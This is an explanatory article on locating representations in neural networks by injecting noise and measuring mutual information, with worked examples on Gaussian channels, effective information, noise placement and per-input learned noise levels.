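# Locating representations in a neural network by injecting noise and measuring mutual information

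## Mutual information, hidden layers and why the measurement needs noise

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a series of steps that each produce a list of numbers. The lists between the input and the output are the hidden layers. The numbers in a layer for a given input are that layer's activity. Each position in the list is a unit, also called a neuron, a node or, in image networks, a channel. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer's activity follows from that of the previous layer. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activity changes from one input to the next.

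Nobody decides in advance what the hidden units will stand for, so a researcher who wants to know where a network represents the identity of an object, or the tense of a verb, has to measure it. One family of methods adds random noise to the activity and calculates how much information about the input or the output remains. The result is in bits, the same unit for every layer and every network, which is a large part of the appeal. The noise is needed because without it the mutual information has, in most networks, the same value at every layer.

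### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy, written H(X), is the uncertainty of a variable X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

A toy input that is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3 has an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify its value.

Now let a single hidden unit T put out 1 when the input is 3, and 0 otherwise. If T is 1, no uncertainty about X remains. If T is 0, three inputs are still possible, which leaves log2 3 = 1.58 bits. The average of what remains is the conditional entropy H(X|T), here ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

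I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Mutual information is symmetric, so H(T) − H(T|X) gives the same number, and this form is easier to use when the unit is unreliable. Suppose the unit outputs the wrong value one time in ten. It now outputs a 1 in 30% of cases, so H(T) = 0.88 bits. Even when the input is known, the errors leave H(T|X) = 0.47 bits. The mutual information drops to 0.41 bits, about half its earlier value, although the unit still responds mostly to the same input. The same formula also works when X is a single feature of the input, such as an object's colour.

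Layers form a chain, since each one computes its activity from the layer before and has no other access to the input. For chains of this kind there is a theorem, the data processing inequality: no processing of a variable can add information about whatever the variable came from. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, write it for a network with L layers and a correct label Y:

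H(X) ≥ I(X;T1) ≥ I(X;T2) ≥ … ≥ I(X;TL)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T1;Y) ≥ I(T2;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(TL;Y)

So a layer can't contain more information about the input than the layers before it. The pixels of an image share at least as much information with the object's identity as the last hidden layer does, even though people often say that the deep layers "find" the object. The deep layers change the form of the information. The inequality holds only for whole layers, so one unit in layer 5 can easily share more information with the input than one unit in layer 2. It also may not hold for a layer that a connection skips, because later layers receive information that bypasses it.

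### The trouble with a noiseless network

An ordinary trained network is deterministic. The same input gives the same activity, down to the last decimal place.

Suppose first that the input varies continuously. The activity of a tanh unit then varies continuously too (tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1), and an exact real number has unlimited decimal places. In H(T) − H(T|X), the first term grows with each decimal place included, while the second stays at zero because X fully determines T. I(X;T) is therefore infinite. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give this result for almost all weights and a broad class of activation functions (the functions that units apply to their summed input), and it holds even for a narrow layer or a single unit.

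Researchers usually work with a finite data set instead and treat each of its n inputs as equally likely, so H(X) = log2 n. With generic weights, no two inputs produce exactly the same weighted sum, so a strictly increasing activation function gives each input its own value. Anyone who knew T exactly could then identify X, so I(X;T) equals log2 n, its maximum. By this measure, even a single unit with random weights represents the entire data set. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) examines a much-studied example, a small tanh network with 4,096 possible inputs and hidden layers that narrow from ten units to three. The true value of I(X;T) is 12 bits at every hidden layer, both before and after training.

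Some networks merge distinct inputs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, outputs zero for every negative sum, so a single unit can discard a lot of information. Wide layers tend to merge inputs only slightly, though. Goldfeld and colleagues ran 10,000 images of handwritten digits through a convolutional tanh network and recorded only whether each unit was above or below zero. This record identified nearly every image, at all layers and throughout training, even though the network's pooling steps discard some values.

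Large language models show this even more clearly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for a standard text-generating transformer with smooth activation functions, different prompts almost surely lead to different activity at the last token, and that ordinary training does not undo this. They also tested 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token activity at any layer of any model. They counted two states as identical if they were within one millionth of each other, while the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the activity of one layer of GPT-2 Small at every token position.

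The finite precision of a computer does not seem to make a model lose much information about its input. The same group rounded the weights of several models to 8 or even 4 bits and still found no collisions. So in a real language model, I(X;T) equals H(X) at every layer for any realistic set of prompts, and the statement "the information is in layer 12" is useless because it is true of every other layer too.

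This happens because mutual information is invariant to any invertible re-parametrisation of T, as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) state. This invariance is usually considered an advantage, but it means that a layer that sorts its inputs by category gets the same score as one that scrambles them reversibly.

### What noise changes

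A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues shows how noise can solve this problem. Their reconstruction still works when an error disturbs each hidden state, as long as the error is smaller than half the distance to the nearest other state. The theorem doesn't guarantee reconstruction for larger errors. Noise that large makes inputs confusable, and the number of inputs affected depends on how the layer has arranged them.

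The simplest version is the Gaussian channel. Let a unit's activity T follow a bell curve with variance 1, and let Z be independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation s. An observer sees only T + Z. The entropy of a bell curve with variance v is ½ log2(2πe·v), where entropy now means the version for continuous variables, written with a small h. The sum T + Z has variance 1 + s². Once T is known, only the noise is left, with variance s². Subtracting gives

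I(T;T + Z) = h(T + Z) − h(Z) = ½ log2(1 + 1/s²)

Two to the power of this number is, roughly, how many levels of activity the observer can tell apart.

| Noise s | Information in bits | Distinguishable levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.1 |

As s shrinks towards zero, the information grows without limit, as in the noiseless case. Each tenfold cut in the noise adds about 3.3 bits, the information in one more decimal digit. For a given variance, a bell curve is the most informative distribution. A real unit's activity seldom follows one, so the formula gives an upper bound, and a closer value has to be estimated.

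The measured information depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so it also depends on the scale of the activity. Multiplying T by ten while leaving the noise at 0.5 raises the measurement from 1.16 to 4.32 bits, even though the multiplication adds no information. A claim such as "this unit carries 3 bits" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the noise level and how that level compares with the unit's range.

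A trained unit shows what the finished sentence can reveal. Goldfeld and colleagues gave a single tanh unit the four inputs from the example above and trained it to separate 3 from the other three. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The unit's output before noise is tanh(wx + b), and training settled on a bias b of about −2.3w while the weight w kept growing. Putting numbers into that formula shows what happens:

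- At w = 0.3 the four outputs are −0.92, −0.76, −0.37 and 0.21. Noise of 0.01 cannot blur gaps that wide, and the information is the full 2 bits.
- At w = 1 the inputs −3 and −1 both land within 0.003 of −1 and have become indistinguishable. About 1.5 bits remain.
- At w = 3 all three inputs of the first class sit within 0.001 of one another. The unit has turned into the yes-or-no detector described earlier, and the information is 0.81 bits.

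Without noise, the mutual information is 2 bits at every one of these stages. With noise, it falls from 2 to 0.81 bits as the unit learns to ignore a distinction that the task does not need. At a much higher noise level, the same weights and inputs produce the opposite trend. The three inputs of the first class are then indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rises as the two classes move apart. A long controversy over whether networks compress their inputs during training depended in large part on choices of this sort.

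### What counts as random in a fixed network

If the analyst adds the noise, the measured mutual information may partly reflect that noise rather than the network alone. Researchers disagree about what to treat as random when studying one network with one set of weights.

On the strictest view, only the inputs are random. Mutual information is always measured between two particular variables, given a third, and in a fixed network it stays finite and informative for many pairs. Examples are two patches of a picture that an image generator makes from random starting values, two words in a language model's sampled reply, and two hidden units where neither determines the other. It breaks down between an input and an exact function of that input, which is the pair needed to compare layers. For that pair, mutual information depends only on which inputs a layer maps to the same activations. A reversible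 network keeps all inputs distinct at every depth, trained or not, so all its layers have the same mutual information with the input.

Others would treat the weights as random, drawing them either from the distribution that many training runs would produce or from a Bayesian posterior, which ranks weights by how well they explain the data. They would then measure how much information the activity carries about the input when the weights are uncertain. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy list noise on the weights among the known remedies. But this may measure a property of the whole distribution rather than of the trained network. Two sets of weights can produce the same outputs through different internal mechanisms, and averaging over both obscures the mechanism in the network at hand. A compromise is to perturb the trained weights only as far as the network's performance allows, and to count the information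 that survives as robustly held. This seems sensible, though even small perturbations may not preserve the particular feature under study, and the researcher still has to choose how large to make them.

Adding noise to a layer's activity leaves the weights, and therefore the mechanism, unchanged. Critics object that the noise level is arbitrary and, correctly, that the result mixes information with geometry. For a deterministic layer with activity T and added noise Z, I(X;T + Z) = h(T + Z) − h(Z). Since h(Z) is constant, the measured value changes only with how the layer spreads out its activity. Even a reversible layer changes the value if it squeezes some inputs together. The best reply is that squeezing is worth detecting, because any later stage of limited precision will find it harder to separate two inputs that lie almost on top of each other. However, the value then describes what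 can be distinguished at a chosen scale, and the network may not have discarded any information.

Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) take a stricter position in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*. They hold that I(X;T) is meaningful only if the system itself includes a mechanism for discarding information. They therefore write each layer as T = S + Z, where S is a deterministic function of the previous noisy layer and Z is the noise, and train the network with the noise in place. The data processing inequality then holds because each layer receives the noisy activity of the one before. It can fail when the noise exists only in the measurement, as the amplified unit above shows.

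Training with noise barely affects performance if the noise is small. In the digit experiments of *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a network without noise made 50 validation errors on average. Networks trained with noise made 50 at a standard deviation of 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. The larger drawback is that training with noise produces a different network. For an existing model that won't be retrained, the only option is often to add noise during measurement, and the result then depends on both the model and the chosen noise.

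### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if the measurement is sound and a layer shares 3 bits with some feature at a sensible noise level, whether this locates a representation depends on what "representation" means. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses of the word in *Use and usability*, a joint work by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. In the loosest sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning anything it depends on statistically, as long as the dependence is not spurious. A stricter sense requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could use. The strictest sense requires that later stages actually use it.

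Mutual information measures representation in the loosest of these senses, which is the one used here. A layer represents a feature, at a stated noise level, if its noisy activity shares information with the feature. This definition is permissive. Baker and colleagues point out that it makes a person's heart rate a representation of their excitement. It also doesn't determine what a representation is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to an edge shares information with the edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a patch of texture, and the measurement doesn't show which of these the cell is about. Mutual information also can't detect error. If someone puts on glasses that flip the image, they will reach to the wrong side, but the information shared between the scene and their visual system is unchanged.

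The most important distinction for locating representations is between information that is present and information that the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes this as the difference between everything one could decode from a state and what later computation does decode. It gives the example of human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the point philosophically. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age even though no system treats them as being about age, and a state inside a machine can likewise have high mutual information with something without being treated as about it. Some philosophers would therefore not call such a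 state a representation. Harding (2023), as summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), counts a pattern of activity as representing a property only if the system uses that information to perform its task.

A feature can be easiest to read at one layer and have more effect at a later one. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had a language model write 28 conversations about planning a research project, between speakers whose expertise ranged from high-school student to professor. No speaker stated their level. A probe, a small model trained to read a feature from a layer's activity, identified the partner's level best at layer 8 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing. By layer 40, its accuracy was close to that of guessing. They then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise and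 added the difference in activity to one of the two runs, a form of activation patching. On a scale where 1 means the change reaches the last layer in full, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

These results come from one model and a small corpus that a version of the same model wrote. The scale also relies on a classifier at the last layer, where expertise is hardly readable any more, so the simpler check is stronger evidence. In that check, patching late layers replaced about a third of the model's five most likely next words, while patching layer 8 replaced almost none.

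The same result appears in smaller models under tighter experimental control. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports on two-layer networks trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read nesting depth from the networks' activity, but removing the directions they relied on had almost no effect. Cutting the one attention link that tracked the most recent open bracket, however, ruined performance.

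A weak probe result is also no reason to rule out a layer. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching middle-layer activity at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from activity that no longer affected the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues' work implies that a failed probe on a language model never means the information is missing, only that the probe could not extract it.

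## Choosing where to inject the noise

In a feedforward network, activity flows only from input to output, so noise affects only what the network computes after the point where it is injected. The injection point determines which layers a measurement can tell apart and what the measured information is about. Below, Y is the network's output, not the correct label, and N and Z are noise.

| Where the noise goes | What the researcher measures | Question it answers |
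|---|---|---|
| Added to a real input | I(X;T), with T computed from X + N | Which inputs does this unit depend on, and how finely? |
| In place of the input | I(N;T) | What can these weights transmit, whatever the data? |
| Added to a hidden layer | I(X;T + Z) | Which inputs can an imprecise reader of this layer tell apart? |
| Added to the output | I(T;Y + Z) | How much does this hidden activity share with an imprecise reading of the output? |

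### Noise added to a real input

Suppose a network has two independent Gaussian inputs, x1 and x2, each with variance 1, and each input receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One hidden unit copies the noisy x1. By the Gaussian channel formula, this unit carries ½ log2(1 + 1/0.01) ≈ 3.33 bits about x1 and none about x2.

Another unit adds the two noisy inputs. Its activity has a variance of 2.02, with 1 from each input and 0.01 from each noise. For an observer who already knows x1, a variance of 1.02 remains, nearly all of it due to x2. For an observer who knows both inputs, only the 0.02 from the noise remains. So

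I(x1;T) = ½ log2(2.02/1.02) = 0.49 bits

I(x1,x2;T) = ½ log2(2.02/0.02) = 3.33 bits

The adding unit carries as much information as the copying unit, but the information is about the sum of x1 and x2. Its information about x1 alone and x2 alone totals 0.99 bits, so a researcher who tested one input at a time would miss the other 2.34 bits. In the measurement for x1, x2 acts as noise with a hundred times the variance of the injected noise. Even without injected noise, the unit would carry only 0.5 bits about x1.

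Input noise is less useful for comparing whole layers. Suppose the layer also has a unit that computes x1 − x2. The sum and the difference together carry 6.66 bits about the pair, the same as the two noisy inputs, because together they determine both noisy inputs. Input noise makes the mutual information finite, but every layer in a stack of reversible layers still gets the same value, as it does without noise.

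Mutual information is also insensitive to the strength of a signal. A unit that multiplies the noisy x1 by 0.001 still carries 3.33 bits, because the multiplication shrinks the signal and the noise equally, but such a weak signal may have little effect on later stages. The researcher also has to decide how much noise to add to each input. Equal noise is natural for pixels but arbitrary for a table of ages and incomes. One alternative is to let an optimiser learn how much noise each part of the input tolerates.

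### Noise in a hidden layer, and the problem of scale

If the noise enters after the weights, the measured information depends on the size of the weights. Suppose a unit computes wx, where x has variance 1, and we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the result. At w = 1 the unit carries ½ log2(1 + 1/0.25) = 1.16 bits about x. At w = 2 it carries ½ log2(1 + 4/0.25) = 2.04 bits. If we added the noise to x instead, the result would be the same for both weights.

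This is a drawback because two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. For example, if a researcher doubles a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights, the network's outputs don't change, but the measured information rises by 0.88 bits.

The usual remedy is to tie the noise to the size of the activity. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for four layers of ResNet18, a common image network. They modelled the small image patches that each layer reads as bell-curve variables with the covariance matrix Σ of real patches. They scaled each set of filters W to the same output power and added noise whose variance was a fixed fraction γ of that power. The mutual information between patches and noisy outputs then has an exact formula, the many-unit version of the one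 above (here the first I inside the brackets is the identity matrix):

½ log2 det(I + WΣWᵀ/γ)

In the three layers after the first, the trained filters carried less information than random filters at every noise level. In one of these layers, at γ = 0.001, the trained filters carried 206 bits and the random filters 261. Both sets had the same total power, so the difference comes from how they spread it. For a given total, the formula gives the most bits when the power is even across directions, and the trained filters spread it less evenly.

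Relative noise has a drawback too, at least when it is scaled to each unit separately. If every unit receives noise with a standard deviation half its own, every unit with bell-curve activity scores 1.16 bits about the input as a whole, whatever it computes. The score can then distinguish these units only when it measures information about a particular feature, such as x1 in the example above. Fixed noise makes better sense when it stands for a real limit, such as the rounding in a chip.

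Injecting noise at every layer creates a further difficulty because the noise accumulates. *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022) describes H(T|X), the entropy of a layer that the input cannot explain, as outside information that enters on the way to the layer. If four layers each copy the previous one and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first carries 1.16 bits about the input and the fourth carries 0.50 bits, although none of them does any processing. A decline in mutual information with depth therefore counts as evidence of compression only after comparison with such a baseline. Injecting noise into one layer per run avoids the problem.

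Noise that is also present during training changes some layers more than others. Goldfeld and colleagues compared the internal activity of their digit networks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for activity in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated activity. The similarities were well above 0, but they fell as the noise grew and were lower in the two middle layers, which researchers often want to study.

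### Noise at the output

A feedforward network computes its hidden layers before its output, so noise added to the output cannot alter them. A researcher can still measure I(T;Y + Z), the information that hidden activity T shares with the noisy output Y + Z, but T itself remains noiseless.

For whole layers the measurement turns out to be useless as a way of finding a location. In a network without skipping connections, each hidden layer fully determines the output Y, so for an observer who knows the layer only the noise is left. Hence, at every layer,

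I(T;Y + Z) = h(Y + Z) − h(Z)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the layer, so the input, the first hidden layer and the last hidden layer all get the same score.

Single units get different scores, but a high score does not always mean that the unit contributes to the output. Suppose units A and B both copy x1, and the output weights A by 1 and B by 0. With output noise of 0.5, both units share 1.16 bits with the output, even though deleting B would not change it. Mutual information has no direction, which *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes for the information between a network's input and output. Here, A and B share information with the output because x1 drives all three.

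Noise at the output can reach the hidden layers if the network feeds its output back in as input. When a language model samples its next word at random and that word is added to the input, the randomness affects the hidden activity at every later step, but not the activity that produced the word. Output noise during training also reaches the hidden layers, though more slowly, because it alters the errors used to adjust the weights.

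### Replacing the input: effective information

Noise can also take the place of real activity. The best-developed measure of this kind is effective information, or EI, which Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, adapted to neural networks from earlier work on complex systems. They define it for a layer L1 and the layer L2 that it feeds:

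EI = I(L1;L2) | do(L1 = Hmax)

The "do" means that the researcher sets the activity of L1 by force, and Hmax stands for the maximum-entropy distribution. For units with a bounded range, that means choosing each unit's value uniformly and independently of the others (white noise). The calculation runs as follows:

1. Divide the range of the activation function, such as 0 to 1 for a sigmoid, into B equal bins.
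2. Draw a random value for each of the n units in L1, feed the values through the weights, and record the m units of L2.
3. Replace each value by its bin. The layer L1 then has Bⁿ possible joint states and L2 has Bᵐ.
4. Repeat many times, count how often each pair of joint states occurs, and calculate the mutual information from the counts.

Because the researcher chose the values of L1 at random, any mutual information between L1 and L2 must come from L1's effect on L2. An ordinary correlation in the data would not guarantee this.

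The bins set the smallest difference that counts, as noise does elsewhere. A connection that copies its input exactly has an EI of 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64. Marrow and colleagues point out that the EI of a single connection rises and falls with the weight in the same way for 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins, so comparisons are safe as long as the number of bins stays the same.

That curve peaks at a weight of e (about 2.72) for a sigmoid, coth(1) (about 1.31) for tanh, and 1 for a ReLU. When the weight is very small, the output barely changes with the input, and when it is very large, a sigmoid unit stays near its maximum for most inputs. The largest weights in a network therefore don't necessarily transmit the most.

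#### Sensitivity and degeneracy

A layer can have strong connections and still transmit little, if their effects overlap. To separate the two, Marrow and colleagues randomise one unit of L1 at a time, hold the others at 0, and measure the information that reaches each unit of L2. The sum over all pairs is the layer's sensitivity. The degeneracy is what the layer loses through overlap:

degeneracy = sensitivity − EI

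A plot of one against the other is what they call the causal plane. Layers on its diagonal have an EI of zero.

An XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is small enough to check by hand. With the other input at 0, each input determines the output, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. The output can hold only 1 bit, so the EI and the degeneracy are both 1 bit. This fits the intended meaning of degeneracy, since nobody can recover both inputs from the output.

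An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, fits less well. With one input held at 0, the output is always 0, so the sensitivity is zero. Under random inputs, however, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, which makes EI 0.81 bits and the degeneracy −0.81 bits. The opposite happens if a layer copies one binary input to two output units. Sensitivity is then 2 bits and EI is 1 bit, so the formula gives 1 bit of degeneracy even though the input is perfectly recoverable. Degeneracy is better read as the difference between sensitivity and EI than as a direct measure of how much a layer merges different inputs.

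A companion measure randomises all the units together and then sums the information over pairs. Marrow and colleagues subtract this sum from EI to estimate joint effects, and call the result feedforward integrated information. For the XOR gate it is the full 1 bit, because neither input alone carries any information about the output. For the AND gate each input alone carries 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits. In a layer of 30 units feeding 30, the pairwise sum is about the same for any sufficiently large number of bins, probably because, as with the adding unit, the other 29 inputs act as noise for each pair.

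#### What happened during training

Marrow and colleagues trained networks on two small tasks. The Iris task was to classify flowers into three species from four measurements, using layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. For handwritten digits, they shrank the images to 5 by 5 pixels and kept only the digits 0 to 4, so that layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units were enough. The main networks used sigmoid units without biases, and each condition had three runs. They computed each EI value from 10 million noise samples.

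EI changed most while training error was falling fastest, and was roughly flat once the networks had begun to overfit. Many hidden and output layers first gained sensitivity and later degeneracy. The layers of the digit network moved further apart in the causal plane than those of the Iris network, and the digit network also developed more feedforward integrated information. With five hidden layers instead of two, the digit network was no less accurate, but its hidden layers hardly moved. The movement was large with a single hidden layer. Tanh and ReLU versions behaved broadly alike.

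These results are suggestive at best. EI depends only on the weights and the activation function, so it is bound to change when the weights change quickly and stay flat when they settle. Marrow and colleagues hypothesise that the differentiation of layers may help a network generalise. Network size is also a limitation. Their convergence checks for the full EI cover layers of up to six units, while the first layer of the digit network has 25 inputs. Even with two bins per unit, those inputs have 33.6 million joint states, too many for 10 million samples to cover.

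#### Later work

Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021), in *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, replaced only the network's input with Gaussian noise and let it pass through all the layers. Deeper layers therefore receive only patterns that earlier layers can produce, whereas Marrow and colleagues inject fresh noise at each layer. Ferianc and colleagues summed the information over each unit's connections and deleted the units with the lowest scores. Their method is useful when privacy rules make the training data unavailable.

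They tested this on 12 small networks for each of two image sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Error generally rose less than with rival methods, especially when they deleted few units, though they call the improvement marginal. The method did worse on MNIST and FashionMNIST, whose images are mostly zeros and look nothing like Gaussian noise. It also got worse with depth. They attribute this to the sum over connections, which treats a unit's inputs as independent, although after several layers they are not.

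Other researchers combine random inputs with noise at the output. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) treats a network's output as the centre of a bell curve whose width comes from the network's prediction error, and draws the inputs uniformly from a box between −L and L. For a reversible network with n inputs and n outputs, and noise of a small standard deviation s, this gives approximately

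EI = n log2(2L) + average of log2|det J| − (n/2) log2(2πe·s²)

where J, the Jacobian, lists how strongly each output responds to each input. No hidden layer needs noise for this, because the measurement runs from input to output. But scale dependence returns: doubling L adds n bits, and so does doubling every output while s stays the same.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, used this approach to compare a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. In a simulated flock of 16 birds, the coarse description's advantage in EI per dimension grew when they added noise to the recorded positions and velocities, and shrank when they added noise to the birds' turning. Averaging removes recording errors but not randomness in the movement itself. Both trends hold only while the model's prediction error stays below a limit they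 set. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) suggests, as future work, that related measures could help researchers interpret deep networks.

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) uses the same name for the compromise described earlier, the information about a real input that remains after perturbing the weights. The two quantities can differ widely for the same layer.

### Driving the network with noise or with data

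The output of the same AND gate can carry different amounts of information about its inputs, depending on how those inputs are distributed. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, the output carries 0.81 bits. If the two inputs are always equal in the data, and 0 and 1 are equally common, the output repeats their shared value and carries 1 bit. If one input is always 0 in the data, the output never changes and carries 0 bits.

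When the inputs are always equal, you can't distinguish an AND gate from a unit that copies x1 and ignores x2, because both share 1 bit with each input. You can tell them apart by setting each input with an independent coin flip. The copying unit then carries 1 bit about x1 and none about x2, while the AND gate carries 0.31 bits about each. Independent noise is therefore better for finding which connections have an effect. It also suits comparisons between networks trained on different data, and questions about inputs not yet collected. If the input that is always 0 in the data is a rare trigger that no test included, the 0 bits measured on the data would be misleading, and the 0.81 bits measured with noise would reveal that the trigger matters.

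To locate a representation, however, a researcher usually needs the data-driven measure. Effective information is measured by injecting white noise, which contains no digits, so it cannot show where a network represents a digit's identity. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) uses the data-driven measure and plots each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the correct label.

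White noise also gives a layer inputs that real data seldom produce. Spiridonov and colleagues measured, in nine image networks, how much of the variation in a layer's input patches a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output. Their results show how strongly the data matter, although this share is not mutual information. Four layers of ResNet50 each turn patches of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs, and the decoder recovered 52%, 85%, 52% and 38% of the variation. At the layer with 85%, about 450 directions held nearly all the variation in the real patches, while the other three layers needed between 870 and 970. White noise would have varied equally in all 1,152 directions at every layer.

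They also compared networks of the same design trained on 10 and on 100 image classes. In the last layer of VGG16, the decoder recovered 98% of the variation for 10 classes and 75% for 100. The gap averaged 12 percentage points over all layers, and it was just as large when they gave the layer under study random weights. The difference therefore came from the activity that reached the layer, which injecting white noise would have replaced.

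A compromise is to shuffle real activity by giving each unit in a layer a value it had for some real input, drawn independently of the other units' values. This keeps each unit's natural range but removes the correlations between units. For the AND gate, it gives 0.81 bits when the two inputs are always equal in the data, and 0 bits when one input is always 0.

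## Learning how much input noise a hidden layer tolerates

Adding equal noise to every part of an input is a crude test when a layer depends on some parts much more than on others. Noise on the word "the" may barely change a layer's activity, while the same noise on "funny" changes it a lot. In *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore use an optimiser to set a separate noise level for each word, making the levels as large as possible while keeping the layer's activity nearly unchanged. If a word tolerates a lot of noise, they conclude that the layer has discarded most of that word's information. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did the same for the pixels of an image in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-wrote both papers and much of the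 later work.

### The procedure

Guan and colleagues start from I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S), where S is a layer's activity. H(X) is the same at every layer, so comparing layers requires only the conditional entropy H(X|S), which they estimate for one input at a time. Below, s is the activity that a particular input produces, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

1. Run the trained network on a sentence and record s. Each word enters the network as a vector of K numbers, and the weights stay fixed throughout.
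2. Give word i its own noise level σi, and add independent Gaussian noise of that size to each of the K numbers in its vector.
3. Run many noisy copies of the sentence through the network and measure how far the activity moves from s.
4. Adjust the levels by gradient descent until they are as large as possible for a small movement.
5. Convert each level into an entropy.

The loss that the optimiser minimises in step 4 is

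L(σ) = −Σ log σi + (1/Kλ) · E‖Φ(x + ε) − s‖² / σS²

where Φ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, ε is the noise, E is the average over noise samples and σS² is the variance of the layer's activity. The first term falls as the noise grows, the second rises as the activity moves, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The entropy in step 5 is that of a bell curve in K dimensions:

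H(Xi|s) = K log σi + (K/2) log(2πe)

Ma and colleagues use the same formulas but normalise differently and set K = 1, since a pixel is a single number. The optimisation has to run again for every input and every layer.

### What the method computes in a linear network

Suppose a hidden unit computes s = w1x1 + w2x2 from two single numbers. Independent noise moves s by an average squared distance of w1²σ1² + w2²σ2², so the loss is

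L = −log σ1 − log σ2 + (w1²σ1² + w2²σ2²) / (λσS²)

With natural logarithms, setting the derivative for each level to zero gives

σi = √(λσS²/2) / |wi|

The learned noise level is proportional to 1/|w|. For example, if the weights are 1 and 0.1 and λσS² = 0.02, the levels are 0.1 and 1. The noise on each input then moves s by the same mean squared distance, 0.01. The noise entropies are −1.27 and 2.05 bits, a difference of log2(10) = 3.32 bits.

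The weights here are also the gradients, since w1 is the rate at which s changes with x1. The method therefore ranks the inputs exactly as gradient size does, and one could read the ranking off the weights without any optimisation. The same is true of a layer with many units. Any smooth network is close to linear for small enough noise, and the noise level for a pixel is then inversely proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared gradients of all the layer's units with respect to that pixel.

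Under this formula, making λ four times larger doubles every level and adds 1 bit to every score, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The negative entropy above is therefore harmless, since the entropy of a continuous variable has no natural zero.

If an input has a weight of zero, noise on it never changes s, so the loss keeps falling as σ grows and σ has no finite optimum. The score of an ignored pixel therefore depends on when the optimiser stops or on the ceiling the programmer sets. It's safe to read such a score as "very large", but not to compare two such scores.

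For nonlinear units, the method can do better than a gradient. Consider a unit that outputs x − 1 when x is above 1, and zero otherwise. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, which suggests that x has no effect on the output. With λσS² at 0.02 as before, the learned noise level is about 0.55, compared with 0.1 for a unit that outputs x unchanged. The level stays finite because wider noise would too often push x past 1, so it reflects how close x is to the point where it starts to affect the output.

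### Making layers comparable

Guan and colleagues want scores that are comparable across layers and networks, a property they call coherency. A plain gradient map can make a layer look more dependent on the input than other layers only because its weights, and therefore its gradients, are large. Dividing the squared distance by the variance σS² removes this effect. If all the activity in a layer becomes four times larger, the squared distance and the variance both grow sixteenfold, so the learned noise levels stay the same.

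Ma and colleagues calibrate each layer instead. They add the same small amount of noise to every pixel and record the average squared distance by which the layer's activity moves. They then tune λ until the learned noise moves the activity by 1.5 times that amount. As a test, they trained VGG-16, a common image network, to classify birds, then divided one layer's weights and biases by four and multiplied the next layer's weights by four. The network's output and their scores didn't change, but the magnitudes of gradient maps and of two related visualisation methods did.

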